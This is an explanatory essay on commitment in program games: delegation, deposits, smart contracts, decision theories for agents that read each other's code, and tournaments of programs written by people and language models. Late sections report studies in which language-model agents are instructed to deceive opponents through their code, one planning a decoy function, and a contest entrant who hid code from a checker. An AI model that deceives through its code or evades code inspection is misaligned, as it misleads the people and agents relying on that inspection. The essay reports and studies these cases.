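The other side may not need to see the instructions every time. *Unobserved Delegation* (Fershtman and Kalai, 1997) lists the probability of observation among the factors that determine whether delegation is beneficial, along with repetition and whether the agent receives orders or incentives. Suppose Row's agent moves second in a prisoner's dilemma, and Column sees the agent's instructions with probability v. Column cooperates unless it sees instructions to defect. Row gets 3 by telling the agent to copy Column. By telling the agent always to defect, Row gets 1 if Column sees the instructions and 5 if it doesn't, an average of 5 − 4v. Telling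 the agent to copy is at least as good when v is 1/2 or more, so spot checks on half the agents would be enough, as long as Row can't tell which ones Column will check.

### Binding only some of a player's actions

A commitment can also narrow a player's choice without fixing it. *The Limits of Commitment* (Bizzotto, Hinnosaar and Vigier, 2022) gives the example of a fishing company whose competitors can see how many boats it sends out but not how much fish it plans to catch. The company commits only to a maximum catch and can still choose to catch less.

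They study a leader who publicly chooses one set of actions from a menu, then picks an action from that set at the same time as a follower picks theirs. If the sets are intervals that don't overlap and together cover every action, the leader does no better than with full commitment and no worse than with none. In one of their examples, two firms choose how much to produce. By their formulas, the leader earns about 0.12 with no commitment and 0.40 if it can commit to an exact quantity. If it can commit only to a small plant or to a large one that must produce at least 1.5 units, it earns 0.15.

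With other menus, the power to commit can leave the leader worse off. Suppose the leader must either commit to producing between 1/8 and 1/3 of a unit, or leave open every quantity except those. If it leaves them open, the follower may expect it to produce just 1/8 and so produce a lot itself. The leader's best reply would fall in the gap, so it settles for 1/8, as the follower expected. To avoid this, the leader commits to the middle range and earns about 0.08, less than it would with no commitment. Designers of partial commitments should look for such gaps.

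Bade and colleagues, whose players both rule out some of their own actions before choosing, apply partial commitment to tax treaties. Two countries that compete for investment may cut taxes further than either would like, with no higher authority to punish them. If each restricts the rates it may set, they can reduce how far taxes fall, although they generally still miss the best joint outcome. This works without penalties in the treaty, but only if the countries can't ignore their limits. Bade and colleagues assume that going back on a restriction is either impossible or too harmful to the player to consider. Partial commitment therefore reduces how much the players have to bind, but it doesn't make the binding any easier.

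As shown earlier, ruling out actions unconditionally doesn't produce cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma. Programs can do better because their restrictions are conditional. Suppose the server controls only half of each programmer's disk, and the two halves are separate prisoner's dilemmas with half the usual payoffs. Two CliqueBots earn 1.5 each on the half the server controls. On the other half, both programmers defect and earn 0.5 each, so each gets a total of 2 instead of 3.

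### Contracts and deposits

If the interpreter can't control the players' actions, a penalty for overriding can take the place of that control. A player who overrides against a cooperator gains 2, so the expected penalty must be more than 2. If inspectors catch four overrides in five, the fine must be more than 2.5. If they also wrongly fine one honest player in ten, then with a fine of F an honest player expects to lose 0.1F and an overrider 0.8F. The difference, 0.7F, must be more than 2, which requires a fine above about 2.86. With a fine of that size, honest players expect a payoff of about 2.71 instead of 3.

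Penalising a player for *overriding* their program is different from penalising them for *defecting*. The court in the earlier example fined anyone who defected, which makes programs unnecessary if both players are subject to it. When one player may not be subject to the court, the other needs to be able to defect against a defector without being fined. A contract that penalises only departures from the program's recorded output allows this.

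A deposit removes the risk that a player can't or won't pay, but somebody has to hold the money. A holder who keeps forfeited deposits has a reason to declare violations that never happened. If the money goes to the other player, that player has a reason to make false accusations. A player who has overridden their program would also pay a holder almost the whole deposit to ignore the violation. Schelling noticed this weakness in the house buyer's bet. Contracts and deposits therefore assume a court or holder who can find out what the players did, will act on it and won't take bribes.

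### Price-matching offers

Courts won't enforce some agreements. In most countries, for instance, they won't uphold a contract between competitors to keep prices high. But shops can get a similar result if each promises to match any competitor's price. Kalai and colleagues cite work from 1986 showing that such promises can make the monopoly price a dominant strategy for every seller.

Suppose two shops with no costs serve 100 customers, each willing to pay up to $500 for one item. If both charge $500, they split the customers and earn $25,000 each. Without price matching, a shop that cuts its price to $499 gets all 100 customers and earns $49,900. If the other shop has promised to match, its price also falls to $499, the customers stay split, and the first shop earns only $24,950.

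Customers enforce the promise here, since each gains by insisting on the lower price. The law or the shop's reputation still has to make it honour its advertisement. A secret discount avoids the arrangement, because customers can't demand that a shop match a price they haven't heard of. The cooperation also comes at the customers' expense, so people other than the players may want to prevent it.

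### Smart contracts

A *smart contract* is a program on a blockchain, a ledger that many computers keep jointly. It can hold the players' deposits and pay them out by fixed rules, so neither player has to trust a single holder. It is also a good way to show everyone the same code that it runs. *Cooperative AI via Decentralized Commitment Devices* surveys what can still go wrong.

The first problem is that somebody decides the order in which submissions enter the ledger. That person may see other people's submissions early, simulate the results and insert their own just ahead of them, which traders call *front-running*. Players in a program game can protect themselves by first submitting a cryptographic fingerprint of their text and revealing the text once both fingerprints are on the ledger. A player who then refuses to reveal should count as a defector and lose the deposit. Otherwise, a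 player could read the other's text and then change their own move by refusing to reveal.

A smart contract also can't read anything outside its ledger. It can move a deposit, but it can't open a disk or check that one is open, so it relies on someone's report. *Cooperative AI via Decentralized Commitment Devices* warns that users may give false reports, and that a go-between who vouches for an AI agent's inner workings could take bribes at little risk, because no single agent could prove the cheating. An attacker might also flood the network so that one side's commitment never arrives.

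Cryptography can prove that a particular program produced a particular output. The survey reported in 2023 that such proofs made each run 10 to 20 times slower for neural networks about the size of GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. Most systems therefore assume compliance, watch for violations and penalise those they catch. This fails when a violation occasionally pays far more than the penalty. Attackers have exploited one such mismatch to cause a loss of $20 million.

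Even a blockchain's ledger can be changed if most of its users agree. In 2016, an attacker drained about $50 million through a bug in a contract on the Ethereum blockchain, and most users switched to an altered version of the blockchain that returned the money. A smart contract therefore binds players only if most of the network keeps enforcing it, including when the result is unpopular.

### Playing again

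Repetition needs no court, holder or network, because the players enforce the agreement themselves. Suppose they value each round at δ times the one before, where the *discount factor* δ can also stand for the chance that there will be another round. They cooperate until somebody defects, and then both defect for good. Cooperating for ever is worth 3/(1 − δ). Defecting brings 5 now and 1 in every later round, worth 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Cooperation is at least as good when

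3 ≥ 5(1 − δ) + δ,

which means δ ≥ 1/2.

The threat is credible because once both players expect defection, each does best to defect. But each player has to find out what the other did and recognise the other when they meet again. A software agent that can return under a new name after each defection never faces punishment.

The stakes also have to stay fairly even. Suppose the payoffs in one round are m times the usual ones. Defecting in that round gains a player 2m but loses them 2δ/(1 − δ) in later rounds, because cooperation ends. With a discount factor of 0.9, a player will defect in any round worth more than nine times the usual amount. A long record of cooperation over small sums is therefore weak evidence about what a player will do when a very large one is at stake.

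If repetition is enough to stop players from overriding CliqueBot in the prisoner's dilemma, it is also enough to make them cooperate without programs. Programs make a difference where repetition isn't enough, such as in a single meeting or a round with unusually high stakes, but there something else has to hold the players to their programs' outputs.

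## Whether an agent that is itself a program is already committed

In the program games described so far, a person writes a program, hands it over and has no further say. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes to Peter Danielson another view of these games, in which a conditional strategy is an algorithm that defines a kind of player, not an intention that a player forms during the game. The player is then the program itself, and the text the other side reads is the player's own way of making decisions.

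CliqueBot is committed automatically, since all it can do is run its code. As the interviewer remarks in Filan, programs like this have their rule hard-coded and never work out which action has the highest expected payoff. It is harder to say whether an agent is committed if its code amounts to "read the other program, then do whatever is best". What that agent does depends on what "best" means, and decision theorists disagree about that.

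### Two copies read each other and deliberate

Suppose Row and Column are agents with identical code. Each reads the other's code, sees that it matches its own, and then deliberates without seeing what the other does. Nothing outside the code can interfere. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) uses almost exactly this example. Each agent knows that both will follow the same policy, but can only find out what that policy does by deciding.

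*Causal decision theory* (CDT) evaluates an action by what it would cause. Row's action has no effect on Column's, so if Row follows CDT, it assigns some probability p to Column cooperating and keeps p fixed while it compares its options. Cooperating is worth 3p and defecting is worth 1 + 4p, as in the ordinary prisoner's dilemma, so Row defects. Column runs the same code, so it defects too, and each gets 1.

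*Evidential decision theory*, or EDT, evaluates an action by how good it would be to learn that one had taken it. Because Column almost certainly makes the same choice as Row, cooperating is worth about 3 to Row and defecting about 1, so Row cooperates.

*Functional decision theory* (FDT) also leads Row to cooperate, but for a different reason. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares 2017) proposes that an agent should ask which output of its decision procedure would have the best results, given everyone who is running or predicting that procedure. Column is running the same procedure as Row, so if it outputs "cooperate", both get 3, and if it outputs "defect", both get 1.

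MacDermott and colleagues trace the disagreement between CDT and FDT to what the agent imagines changing. Row could imagine changing what the code does only on Row's own machine, which leaves Column's action the same, or wherever the code runs, which changes Column's action too.

An EDT or FDT agent can cooperate even with an imperfect copy of itself. Suppose random faults make the two actions match only with probability r. Cooperating then has an expected payoff of 3r, and defecting has one of r + 5(1 − r) = 5 − 4r, so the agent cooperates when r is above 5/7, or about 71%. A CDT agent defects whatever r is.

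Identical code doesn't guarantee identical actions, though, because a program can check which player it is running for, as in the unequal split.

Someone might object that two identical programs are one individual, so there is no game between them. Howard answers that the programs could compare only the routines they use for the prisoner's dilemma. They could then differ in every other respect, like two people who share a single gene.

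### When one copy sees the other's action

EDT and FDT recommend different actions if one agent learns what the other has done. Suppose Column predicts Row's response from their shared code and then cooperates, and Row sees this before acting.

A CDT agent in Row's position takes 5 instead of 3. So does an EDT agent, because Row already knows what Column did and its own action is no longer news about it. An FDT agent cooperates. Column cooperated only because it worked out what this procedure does on seeing cooperation, and if the procedure defected at that point, Column would have defected. Column can foresee all this, which gives the following payoffs:

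| Both agents use | Neither sees the other's action | Row sees Column's action |
|---|---|---|
| CDT | 1 each | 1 each |
| EDT | 3 each | 1 each |
| FDT | 3 each | 3 each |

The earlier test for a program game was whether a player who knew the other side's action would change their own. An FDT agent facing a copy of itself passes this test even though nothing stops it from defecting.

An FDT agent defects against a program that always cooperates, and gets 5, because the program's move doesn't depend on how the agent decides. It defects against a program that always defects for the same reason.

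### The case for causal decision theory

CDT agents can see the value of commitment. If a CDT agent has to submit a program and expects the other player to submit CliqueBot, it submits CliqueBot too, because doing so *causes* the other program to cooperate and gets the agent 3 instead of 1. It defects only if it is free to choose after the programs have read each other.

Yudkowsky and Soares make the same point about Newcomb's problem, where a reliable predictor has put $1,000,000 in a closed box only if it predicted that the agent would leave a visible $1,000 behind. A CDT agent takes the $1,000 as well and usually finds the closed box empty. But before the prediction, it would gladly have accepted an offer to bind it to leaving the $1,000.

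A deliberating program can face Newcomb's problem in a program game. Howard imagines a program on a fast computer that predicts a slower program's move and copies it. He concludes that the slower program does best to cooperate, despite the dominance argument for defecting. A CDT *author* would therefore write a slow program that cooperates, but a slow program that itself reasoned by CDT would treat the fast program's prediction as already settled, so it would defect and get a payoff of 1.

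Yudkowsky and Soares think that agents that have to commit themselves in this way have the wrong theory of rational choice. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, who refereed their paper for a journal, disagrees. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, he accepts that two copies would do better if both were irrational and cooperated, but says this doesn't make cooperating rational. Which kind of agent an engineer should build is a separate question from what an agent should choose in a given situation. The best agent to build also depends on the environment, since an engineer shouldn't build an FDT agent if somebody punishes agents for using FDT.

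He also describes a case where FDT agents do worse without anyone setting out to punish them. A man knows that having a child would make him miserable. He believes his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended not having children, the man would probably not exist, and he values existing. FDT therefore recommends having the child, and by following it he has a worse life than a CDT agent would.

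A more technical objection is that FDT asks the agent to suppose something mathematically impossible. If the code outputs "cooperate", then "this code outputs defect" is false in the same way as a wrong sum. Anything can be derived from a false statement of that kind, so it isn't clear which consequences the agent should consider. Schwarz says that Yudkowsky and Soares flag this as the main open question for their theory. The intended answer is obvious for two exact copies but much less so for two programs that are merely similar.

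### The reply from functional decision theory

Yudkowsky and Soares compare the copies to two calculators on opposite sides of the world, both working out 6288 + 1048. It would be a mistake to imagine one correctly showing 7336 while the other correctly showed something else. On their view, a CDT agent makes this mistake when it holds its copy's action fixed and varies its own.

They also answer the complaint that some environments punish FDT. They argue that a test is unfair if it rewards or punishes agents for how they decide, but fair if it responds only to what agents do or are predicted to do. Newcomb's problem is fair by this standard, because the predictor responds only to the choice it predicts.

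By this standard, FairBot is a fair opponent and CliqueBot isn't. FairBot responds to what the other program will do, so an FDT agent whose code is simple enough to analyse has a good reason to cooperate with it. CliqueBot responds only to the other program's text, so an FDT agent that meets it gets a payoff of 1, while a copy of CliqueBot would have got 3.

This limits what FDT can offer in a program game. Yudkowsky and Soares write that FDT agents have "no need for ratification procedures or binding precommitments". That can be true when the other side responds to what the agent will do. But when the other side compares texts, an FDT agent has the same reason as a CDT agent to replace itself with the required text beforehand.

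### Binmore's objection

Howard took up the economist Ken Binmore's idea of players with visible Gödel numbers, but Binmore himself rejected cooperation in the one-shot prisoner's dilemma. LaVictoire and colleagues note that his analysis dismisses it as irrational. In a 1987 paper they quote, he argues that a rational player can't just assume that its opponents reason as it does, but must be able to cope with other kinds of opponent and exploit them when they play badly.

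Binmore's requirement is a fair challenge to Rapoport's argument, in which each player assumes the other will decide the same way. It is less of a problem when programs can check how the other will decide. PrudentBot gets a payoff of 5 against a program that always cooperates, yet it cooperates with its own copies, so a program can exploit bad play without defecting against everyone. Binmore could answer that cooperating is itself bad play, because defecting is the best response to it. But no program can exploit PrudentBot, and one that tries gets a payoff of 1.

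Binmore's other objection is about enforcement. The philosopher David Gauthier had argued for *constrained maximisation*, a disposition to cooperate with those who would cooperate in return. In *Social Contract II*, Binmore (1988) writes that "to announce a commitment is not to make a commitment". He agrees that people would often gain from unbreakable commitments, but calls it indefensible to suppose that they can make them without something to enforce them.

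Binmore is equally suspicious of enforcement whose source is unexplained. When another theorist proposed a bargaining game in which a referee organises a lottery, he asked who had set up the game, where the referee came from and what made the players obey the rules. The same questions apply to an interpreter. If they have good answers, he could presumably accept the CliqueBot equilibrium as a result about a different game, one that has commitment in its rules, and still say that rational players defect in the original.

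Gauthier's theory also depends on people recognising each other's dispositions. Binmore (2006), in *Why do people cooperate?*, rejects this as the "Transparent Disposition Fallacy" and points out that any newspaper is full of examples of successful deceit. Source code is easier to inspect than a face, but the objection still applies unless the code an agent shows is the code it runs.

### Functional decision theory as a theory of commitments

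Some people think the two sides are answering different questions. In their view, FDT describes which commitments an agent should make and keep, while CDT describes which act is best for an agent that hasn't made any.

Blackmail shows the difference. Suppose a blackmailer can reliably predict who would pay, and threatens to reveal a person's secret only if it expects that person to pay. Anyone who can commit beforehand never to pay should do so, and CDT recommends this because the commitment causes the blackmailer to leave them alone. The dispute is about a victim who made no commitment and now faces a demand for $1. An FDT agent refuses, because agents who refuse rarely receive such threats. Schwarz thinks refusing would be insane, because the threat has already been made and the victim can no longer avoid it. If FDT is about commitments, Schwarz can be right that the victim should now pay,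 even if FDT is right that the victim should have committed beforehand to refusing.

The reading fits program games well, because players commit in advance by submitting a program. It also explains why CDT authors and FDT agents so often end up with the same behaviour. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes a similar suggestion, that transparent agents may be better off with irrevocable "action protocols" than acting on whatever they intend at the time.

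Yudkowsky and Soares claim that an agent can adopt the best disposition on the spot, even if it has made no commitment beforehand. Under FDT, two copies that had never thought about the prisoner's dilemma would still have reason to cooperate. If FDT only describes commitments, it doesn't apply to these copies, because they have made none, and under CDT they should defect.

A defender of the commitment reading can say that one general resolution is enough. An agent could resolve early on to act from then on in whatever way it would have been best to commit to, which would cover situations it never foresaw. But something has to make the resolution hold when breaking it would benefit the agent, which is Binmore's objection again. Whether it holds is largely a matter of psychology for a person, but for a program it depends on whether the resolution changes the code that will choose the action.

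### If the agent can rewrite itself first

If each of the two identical CDT agents can replace its own code before the other reads it, they are playing an ordinary program game. If one turns itself into CliqueBot with probability x, the other gains 2x on average by doing the same instead of keeping its code and defecting. Even if replacing its code lowered its payoff by 0.1, rewriting would be worthwhile when x was above 5%.

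As with submitted programs, the new code has to be final, and both agents must be able to bind themselves in this way.

A CDT agent cares whether its code is read before or after it can rewrite itself, but an FDT agent doesn't. Suppose Column reads Row's code and decides what to do on Monday, Row can rewrite itself on Tuesday, and both act on Wednesday. If Row is a CDT agent, it has no reason to make itself cooperate with Column, because its new code can't affect a decision Column made on Monday. It would make itself cooperate only with agents that read its code from Tuesday onwards. An FDT agent would treat Monday's reading like any other accurate prediction, and cooperate if Column's action depended on that prediction.

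### Why fixed code isn't enough

An agent's code can be completely fixed and still lead it to break the agreement. Consider a program with three steps:

1. If the other text matches this one, plan to cooperate.
2. Work out what the other program plans to do at step 1.
3. Switch to whichever action pays more against that plan.

When two copies of this program play each other, each plans to cooperate, reads that the other plans the same, and switches to defecting. Step 3 is an override written into the program's text. It harms the opponent less than an override by the owner would, because an opponent that reads to the end can predict it and defect too. An opponent that stops reading at step 1 and cooperates gets 0.

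A step that reconsiders isn't always a problem. If step 3 were "switch only if both copies would gain from switching", the two programs would still cooperate after reconsidering. A reader therefore has to work out what the whole program does, and can infer very little from the fact that nobody can edit it.

### Being predictable, being unable to change and not wanting to

People who say that a program is "committed" may mean that others can predict what it will do, that it can't do anything else, or that it doesn't want to. One of these can be true without the others. Everyone can predict with certainty that a CDT agent will defect against its copy. A program can also be unable to change even though its code is too tangled for the other player to predict anything from it.

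An agent may not want to defect, either because of how it reasons, as with FDT, or because of what it cares about. Schwarz prefers the second approach. If each copy cares about the other's payoff as much as its own, cooperating is the dominant choice, and CDT agents cooperate without any commitment. With the payoffs used here, an agent that gives the other's payoff a weight of w values cooperating at 3 + 3w and defecting at 5 if the other cooperates. If the other defects, it values cooperating at 5w and defecting at 1 + w. Cooperating is better in both cases if w is above 2/3.

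Strictly speaking, agents that value each other's payoffs are no longer in a prisoner's dilemma, because the payoffs are supposed to include everything they care about. Howard says the same about relatives with shared genes, whose interests coincide. Agents that value each other's payoffs are also easy to exploit. The table shows the original payoffs, which leave out the value an agent places on the other's payoff.

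| Agent | Could it defect after reading a copy? | Would it prefer to? | Payoff against a copy | Payoff against always-defect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CDT, free to choose | Yes | Yes | 1 | 1 |
| CDT, after locking itself into CliqueBot | No | The original agent would | 3 | 1 |
| FDT | Yes | No | 3 | 1 |
| CDT, caring equally about both payoffs | Yes | No | 3 | 0 |

An agent that doesn't want to defect needs no further commitment if the code the other side reads really does choose the action. The agent's owner may still defect, though. Suppose two firms each use a copy of the same FDT agent, and Row's owner can see both outputs and then enter a different action by hand. The owner's choice isn't an output of the code the agents share, so the agents' reasons for cooperating don't apply to it, and an owner who wants 5 instead of 3 will defect. If Column's agent knows about this, it should defect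 too, because its output has no bearing on what Row's side finally does. An owner who can retrain or replace the agent after Column has read it creates the same problem, even if the original agent would have cooperated.

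## Testing programs written by people and by language models

Several groups have collected programs for games of this kind and run them with one another's code as input. The organisers ran each program as submitted, and no author could override an output. The results therefore show what people and language models write when they know the output will bind them, but not whether they can bind themselves.

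### Tournaments between people's programs

In 2013, members of an online forum held a one-shot prisoner's dilemma tournament with 21 entries. Each program played every other entry once, but not itself. In each match, a program received its opponent's source code and had ten seconds to cooperate or defect. The entry with the highest total score won half a bitcoin.

The top three programs ignored the other program's code and acted at random. A participant then ran the tournament another 100 times, and the order changed:

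| What the program did | Score in the tournament | Average over 100 more runs |
|---|---|---|
| Defected at random, about 80% of the time | 39 (first) | 34.95 |
| Tossed a coin | 38 (second) | 32.03 |
| Tossed a coin | 36 (third) | 32.48 |
| Defected against everyone | 34 | 36.15 |
| Waited nine seconds, then defected, except against programs that always cooperate | 33 | 37.08 |
| Always cooperated (three entries) | 24, 26 and 28 | About 26.1 each |

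The program with the best average waited nine seconds to hurt opponents that simulated it. An opponent that ran it twice ran out of time and scored 0, instead of the 1 it would have got from mutual defection. The delay earned the program no points directly, but lowering a rival's score helps when only the highest total wins a prize, so the contest was not quite the game in its payoff table. CliqueBot also had little chance to cooperate, because copies of a program never played each other and the rules banned entrants from copying one another's code.

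Some programs only searched their opponents' code for particular words. One searched for "quine", "eval" and "thread". It cooperated with the entry that defected against everyone because that entry's code contained "quine", and it would also have cooperated with a plain always-defect program, because that code would contain none of the three words. Another entrant's program tried to recognise itself by a made-up name, and the entrant later invited everyone to paste that name into their own code.

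The organiser held entrants to the programs they submitted, but entrants were free to announce one program and submit another. Before the deadline, one entrant announced a program that would cooperate only with programs that cooperate with always-cooperate, but submitted one that defected against exactly those programs.

The following year's tournament had matches of 100 rounds and let programs simulate each other. Eight of the ten entries tested against copies of themselves cooperated in every round. Repetition could explain much of this cooperation, since a program could punish an early defection later in the match.

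*The Darwin Game* (2020) announced another contest. The announcement and the discussion below it include a more serious attempt to compare texts. In each turn, two programs each output a whole number from 0 to 5. If the numbers added up to 5 or less, each program scored its own number, and otherwise neither scored. Programs that scored well received more copies in the next round.

Several entrants formed a clique whose programs shared an opening section and ended with a private section for later rounds. Each program checked that its opponent's opening section matched its own. It also checked that every line of the private section was indented, to stop that section from running early.

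One member joined the clique intending to betray it. After more than eight hours of work, this member found a character that the checking routine treated as the end of a line but Python did not. Using it in place of the real line endings turned much of the shared section into one long comment, which Python skips. The other programs therefore read the clique's code in the file while Python ran the member's own code, even though the organiser ran the file exactly as submitted.

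The same entrant used a text cue that is harder to fake than a word like "quine", which any program can include. The program simulated an opponent only if its code contained at most two opening brackets. Every entry needed two to define its required functions, so an opponent could pass this check only by doing without calls that might crash a simulation.

### Whether language models can read strategies

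Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner began by testing whether language models understand strategic code. They took 239 strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma from a public Python library and asked 12 models to predict whether each strategy would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates.

OpenAI's o4-mini was the most accurate model, at about 88%, and its accuracy was still 84% when the researchers replaced the names in the code with meaningless strings. Some models needed to reason step by step first to do well. Prompting Mistral Small to do this raised its accuracy from 40% to 80%. Taken together, the models were less accurate on strategies that used random numbers.

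An error rate of 12% would be low enough for cooperation in the one-shot game. If programs mistook a copy for a defector 12% of the time, and a defector for a copy equally often, the expected payoff would be 2.87 for each of two cooperators and 1.48 for a defector facing one of them. But the library's contributors weren't trying to disguise their strategies, and a single accuracy figure doesn't separate the two kinds of mistake. A language model also reads the code only while it is writing a program. During play, that program can check its opponent's code only with the text searches the model included.

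### Programs rewritten over ten rounds

In their main experiments, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner used Kimi-K2, a language model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, to write programs for two players. Each run had ten "meta-rounds", which went as follows:

1. Each agent described a strategy in English and then wrote it as a Python function.
2. The two functions played a match of the base game. Each could read the other's current source code during the match.
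3. Both agents saw the results and the other's code, and wrote new functions for the next meta-round.

One base game was a ten-round prisoner's dilemma with payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0. The other was the Coin Game, in which a red player and a blue player move around a small grid collecting coins. A player gains 1 point for collecting any coin, but if the coin is the other player's colour, the other player loses 2 points. Players cooperate by collecting only coins of their own colour.

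The agents differed only in their instructions. *Payoff-maximising* agents were told to get the highest score they could. *Cooperative* agents had the same goal but were told not to deceive or harm the opponent, though they could defend themselves. *Deceptive* agents were invited to mislead the opponent, including through the way they wrote their code. The researchers ran each pairing ten times.

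All three types earned their highest average payoffs when paired with a cooperative agent. The other two types exploited cooperative agents only moderately, and deceptive agents didn't earn much more than their opponents. Average payoffs don't directly show how often the programs cooperated.

To classify the strategies, the researchers gave another model, GPT-4o, each agent's code and its description in English. GPT-4o judged that deceptive agents tried to exploit their opponents most often and were the only ones to use feints often. It judged that cooperative agents mostly defended themselves and sometimes copied the opponent's code. After the first meta-round, it found a link between an agent's program and the opponent's previous one in all but 9.9% of cases. GPT-4o could read the agents' plans in English, which the opponents never saw, so it could count a program as a feint because the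 agent intended to mislead, whether or not the opponent was fooled.

One deceptive agent in the Coin Game planned to predict its opponent's next move, choose the best reply, and hide this behind a decoy function and comments describing a simple rule. The finished program has neither the decoy nor the comments, so anyone who reads its main loop can see the prediction. The program also doesn't read the opponent's current code. It uses a copy the agent made of the opponent's rule from the previous meta-round, so the prediction would fail if the opponent had changed that rule.

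In both games, programs inspected their opponents' code most in the first meta-round and much less afterwards. In the prisoner's dilemma, they also became simpler and settled on variants of tit for tat, which doesn't require reading the other program's code. By then the agents were mostly playing an ordinary repeated game. They could punish a defection later in the same match or respond to an unwelcome program by submitting a different one in the next meta-round.

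Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner describe the results as approximate program equilibria. Two plain tit-for-tat programs are not an exact equilibrium, because each scores 30 over ten rounds, while a program that cooperates for nine rounds and defects in the last would score 32 against tit-for-tat. A program that reads its opponent's text could see the planned defection and refuse to cooperate from the start. A stricter test would hold one program fixed and search for the best reply to it.

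Their evolutionary analysis doesn't do this either. The researchers used the average payoffs between the three types to calculate how a population would change if types that earned more became more common. In the Coin Game, payoff-maximising agents took over from every starting mixture. In the prisoner's dilemma, a population of cooperative agents was stable, and so was a population of deceptive ones. The calculation compares only three sets of instructions, not all the programs that somebody could write. Deceptive agents don't necessarily all defect, because the label describes only what they were told to do.

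During each match, the experimenters' software carried out whatever the functions returned, and the agents could rewrite their code only between matches. Kimi-K2 therefore never had to decide whether to follow a program's output.

### Cooperating with similar programs

In a smaller experiment, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner asked DeepSeek-V3 to write programs that compare the opponent's code with their own and decide whether to cooperate based on how similar it is. Two agents wrote their programs independently, and the programs then played 20 rounds. Over ten runs, 85.5% of moves were cooperative. After a round in which both programs had cooperated, each cooperated again in 305 of 306 cases, so most of the defections must have come from pairs that were slow to reach mutual cooperation or never did.

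This result is encouraging for anyone who wants cooperation without identical texts, but the instructions contributed a good deal to it. They suggested cooperating at first and using tit for tat when the opponent's code was hard to judge. Two programs that followed this advice would cooperate throughout without comparing code. The instructions also suggested counting the words "cooperate" and "defect" in the opponent's code, which a defector could exploit as easily as the word cues in the 2013 tournament. Both programs in each match came from agents with the same instructions, so the experiment didn't test how often a disguised defector would escape detection.

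The software enforced the programs' moves here too. The agents couldn't revise their code during the match, but the match was still a repeated game of 20 rounds.

### Policies written in reply to other policies

A *policy* is a rule for choosing actions. In most machine learning, it is a neural network with millions of numerical parameters, which is hard for another agent to read. Two networks can behave identically but have quite different lists of parameters, because reordering a network's internal units changes only the list. In *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving*, Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025) avoid this problem by writing policies as source code.

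In their method, o4-mini reads one agent's code and writes a program for the other agent in response. The software runs the new program and reports errors and payoffs, which the model uses to revise it. The agents then swap roles. At the end, the method returns the pair of programs with the highest total payoff.

The finished policies don't take the other program's code as input, though. The language model reads that code when it writes a policy, but the policy can't respond if the code changes. CliqueBot's threat to defect against a program with different text depends on being able to respond to such a change.

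Lin and colleagues tested the method on three games in which two agents each choose one of three actions and receive the same payoff as each other. In one game, the best combination gives each agent 11, but if only one agent switches to its second action, both get −30. The programs quickly reached the best outcome in all three games. They did less well at a task in which two agents had to meet at pieces of food on a grid and pick them up together. Results on this task varied widely, and performance fell in later steps.

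None of these tasks gives either agent a reason to defect, so a printout of the two actions would work as well as enforcement.

The prisoner's dilemma would be harder for this method. Suppose both initial programs always cooperate. The model's best reply for Row is to defect, which produces payoffs of 5 and 0. Its best reply for Column is then to defect as well, which produces 1 and 1. The method keeps the pair of programs with the highest total payoff, so it would return the pair in which Row defects and Column cooperates, which isn't an equilibrium.

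In these tests, too, the experimenters' software executed the code. Agents revised the code repeatedly to search for good programs, not to build trust between separate encounters.

### Games in which each player submits a number

Todorov, ten Napel and Müller (2026), in *Parametric Open Source Games*, replace program texts with numbers. In their simplest version, each player chooses a number from −5 to 5, and the probability that Row cooperates is

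σ(Row's number + γ × Column's number), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ).

Column's probability uses the same formula with the numbers swapped. The function σ turns any number into a probability, giving 1/2 at zero and about 0.99 at 5. The *coupling* γ sets how strongly each player's action depends on the other's number, with no dependence when γ is zero.

Suppose both numbers are zero, so each player cooperates half the time, and Row raises its number slightly. Row then cooperates a little more often. Each time it cooperates instead of defecting, it loses 2 if Column cooperates and 1 if Column defects, an average of 1.5. Column also cooperates more often, by γ times as much. Each time Column cooperates instead of defecting, Row gains 3 if Row cooperates and 4 if Row defects, an average of 3.5. Row therefore gains overall if 3.5γ is more than 1.5, or when γ > 3/7 (about 0.43).

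Todorov and colleagues tested this with simulated players that repeatedly adjusted their numbers in whichever direction raised their own payoffs. In tests of 100 values of γ, with 20 random starts each, cooperation became dominant close to the predicted value.

Learning can move players towards cooperation even when cooperation isn't stable. At γ = 0.7, it does so at first, but if both players choose 5, either can gain almost 1 by switching to a much lower number. At γ = 1.5, the researchers found that both players choosing 5 is an equilibrium.

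The formula shows why it holds at 1.5, and how much this game differs from an ordinary program game. Each player's number now affects the other player's action more than their own. If Column chooses 5 and Row drops to −5, Row still cooperates 92% of the time but Column cooperates only 8% of the time, and Row's payoff falls from about 3 to 0.31. Mutual defection isn't an equilibrium, because if both players have chosen −5, Row can switch to 5 and get about 4.55.

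The experimenters chose the rule by which each player responds, so no player can choose to ignore the other, as they could in an ordinary program game. The experimenters therefore supplied the conditional promise as well as its enforcement.

In a further experiment, the players also learned how strongly to respond to each other, using a small neural network. They reached high payoffs if they started with a strong response, but didn't reliably learn to cooperate if they started with none. This experiment comes closer than the other studies to testing whether agents would develop conditional commitments by themselves, and the result isn't encouraging. But it comes from five runs per setting with one simple learning method, so a better learner might develop them.

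The players adjusted their numbers many times, but the adjustments were steps in a calculation about a one-shot game, so the players couldn't build a reputation or punish each other in a later round.

### An experiment on commitment itself

To test commitment, an experimenter would have to vary enforcement, which all these studies held fixed. The simplest version would use the one-shot prisoner's dilemma, with a new partner each time and no chance to rewrite a program after seeing the results. Two language models would each submit a program, and the programs would read each other. In half the games, the programs' outputs would take effect automatically. In the other half, each model would see both programs and both outputs, and could then privately override its own program's output.

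If the models try only to maximize their scores, those in the second group should all defect. A model that lets "cooperate" stand might be treating its program as a commitment, or it might cooperate with any partner that seems likely to cooperate back. To help distinguish these explanations, a third group could see the same kind of information about a partner without having submitted programs themselves. If they cooperated just as often, the second group's cooperation would probably not be due to having submitted programs.

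The experimenter could also offer the chance to override in only some games. If every program chose to cooperate, but each player got the chance to override 30% of the time and the models always used it to defect, 70% of actions would be cooperative. A higher rate of cooperation would mean that some models had declined the chance.

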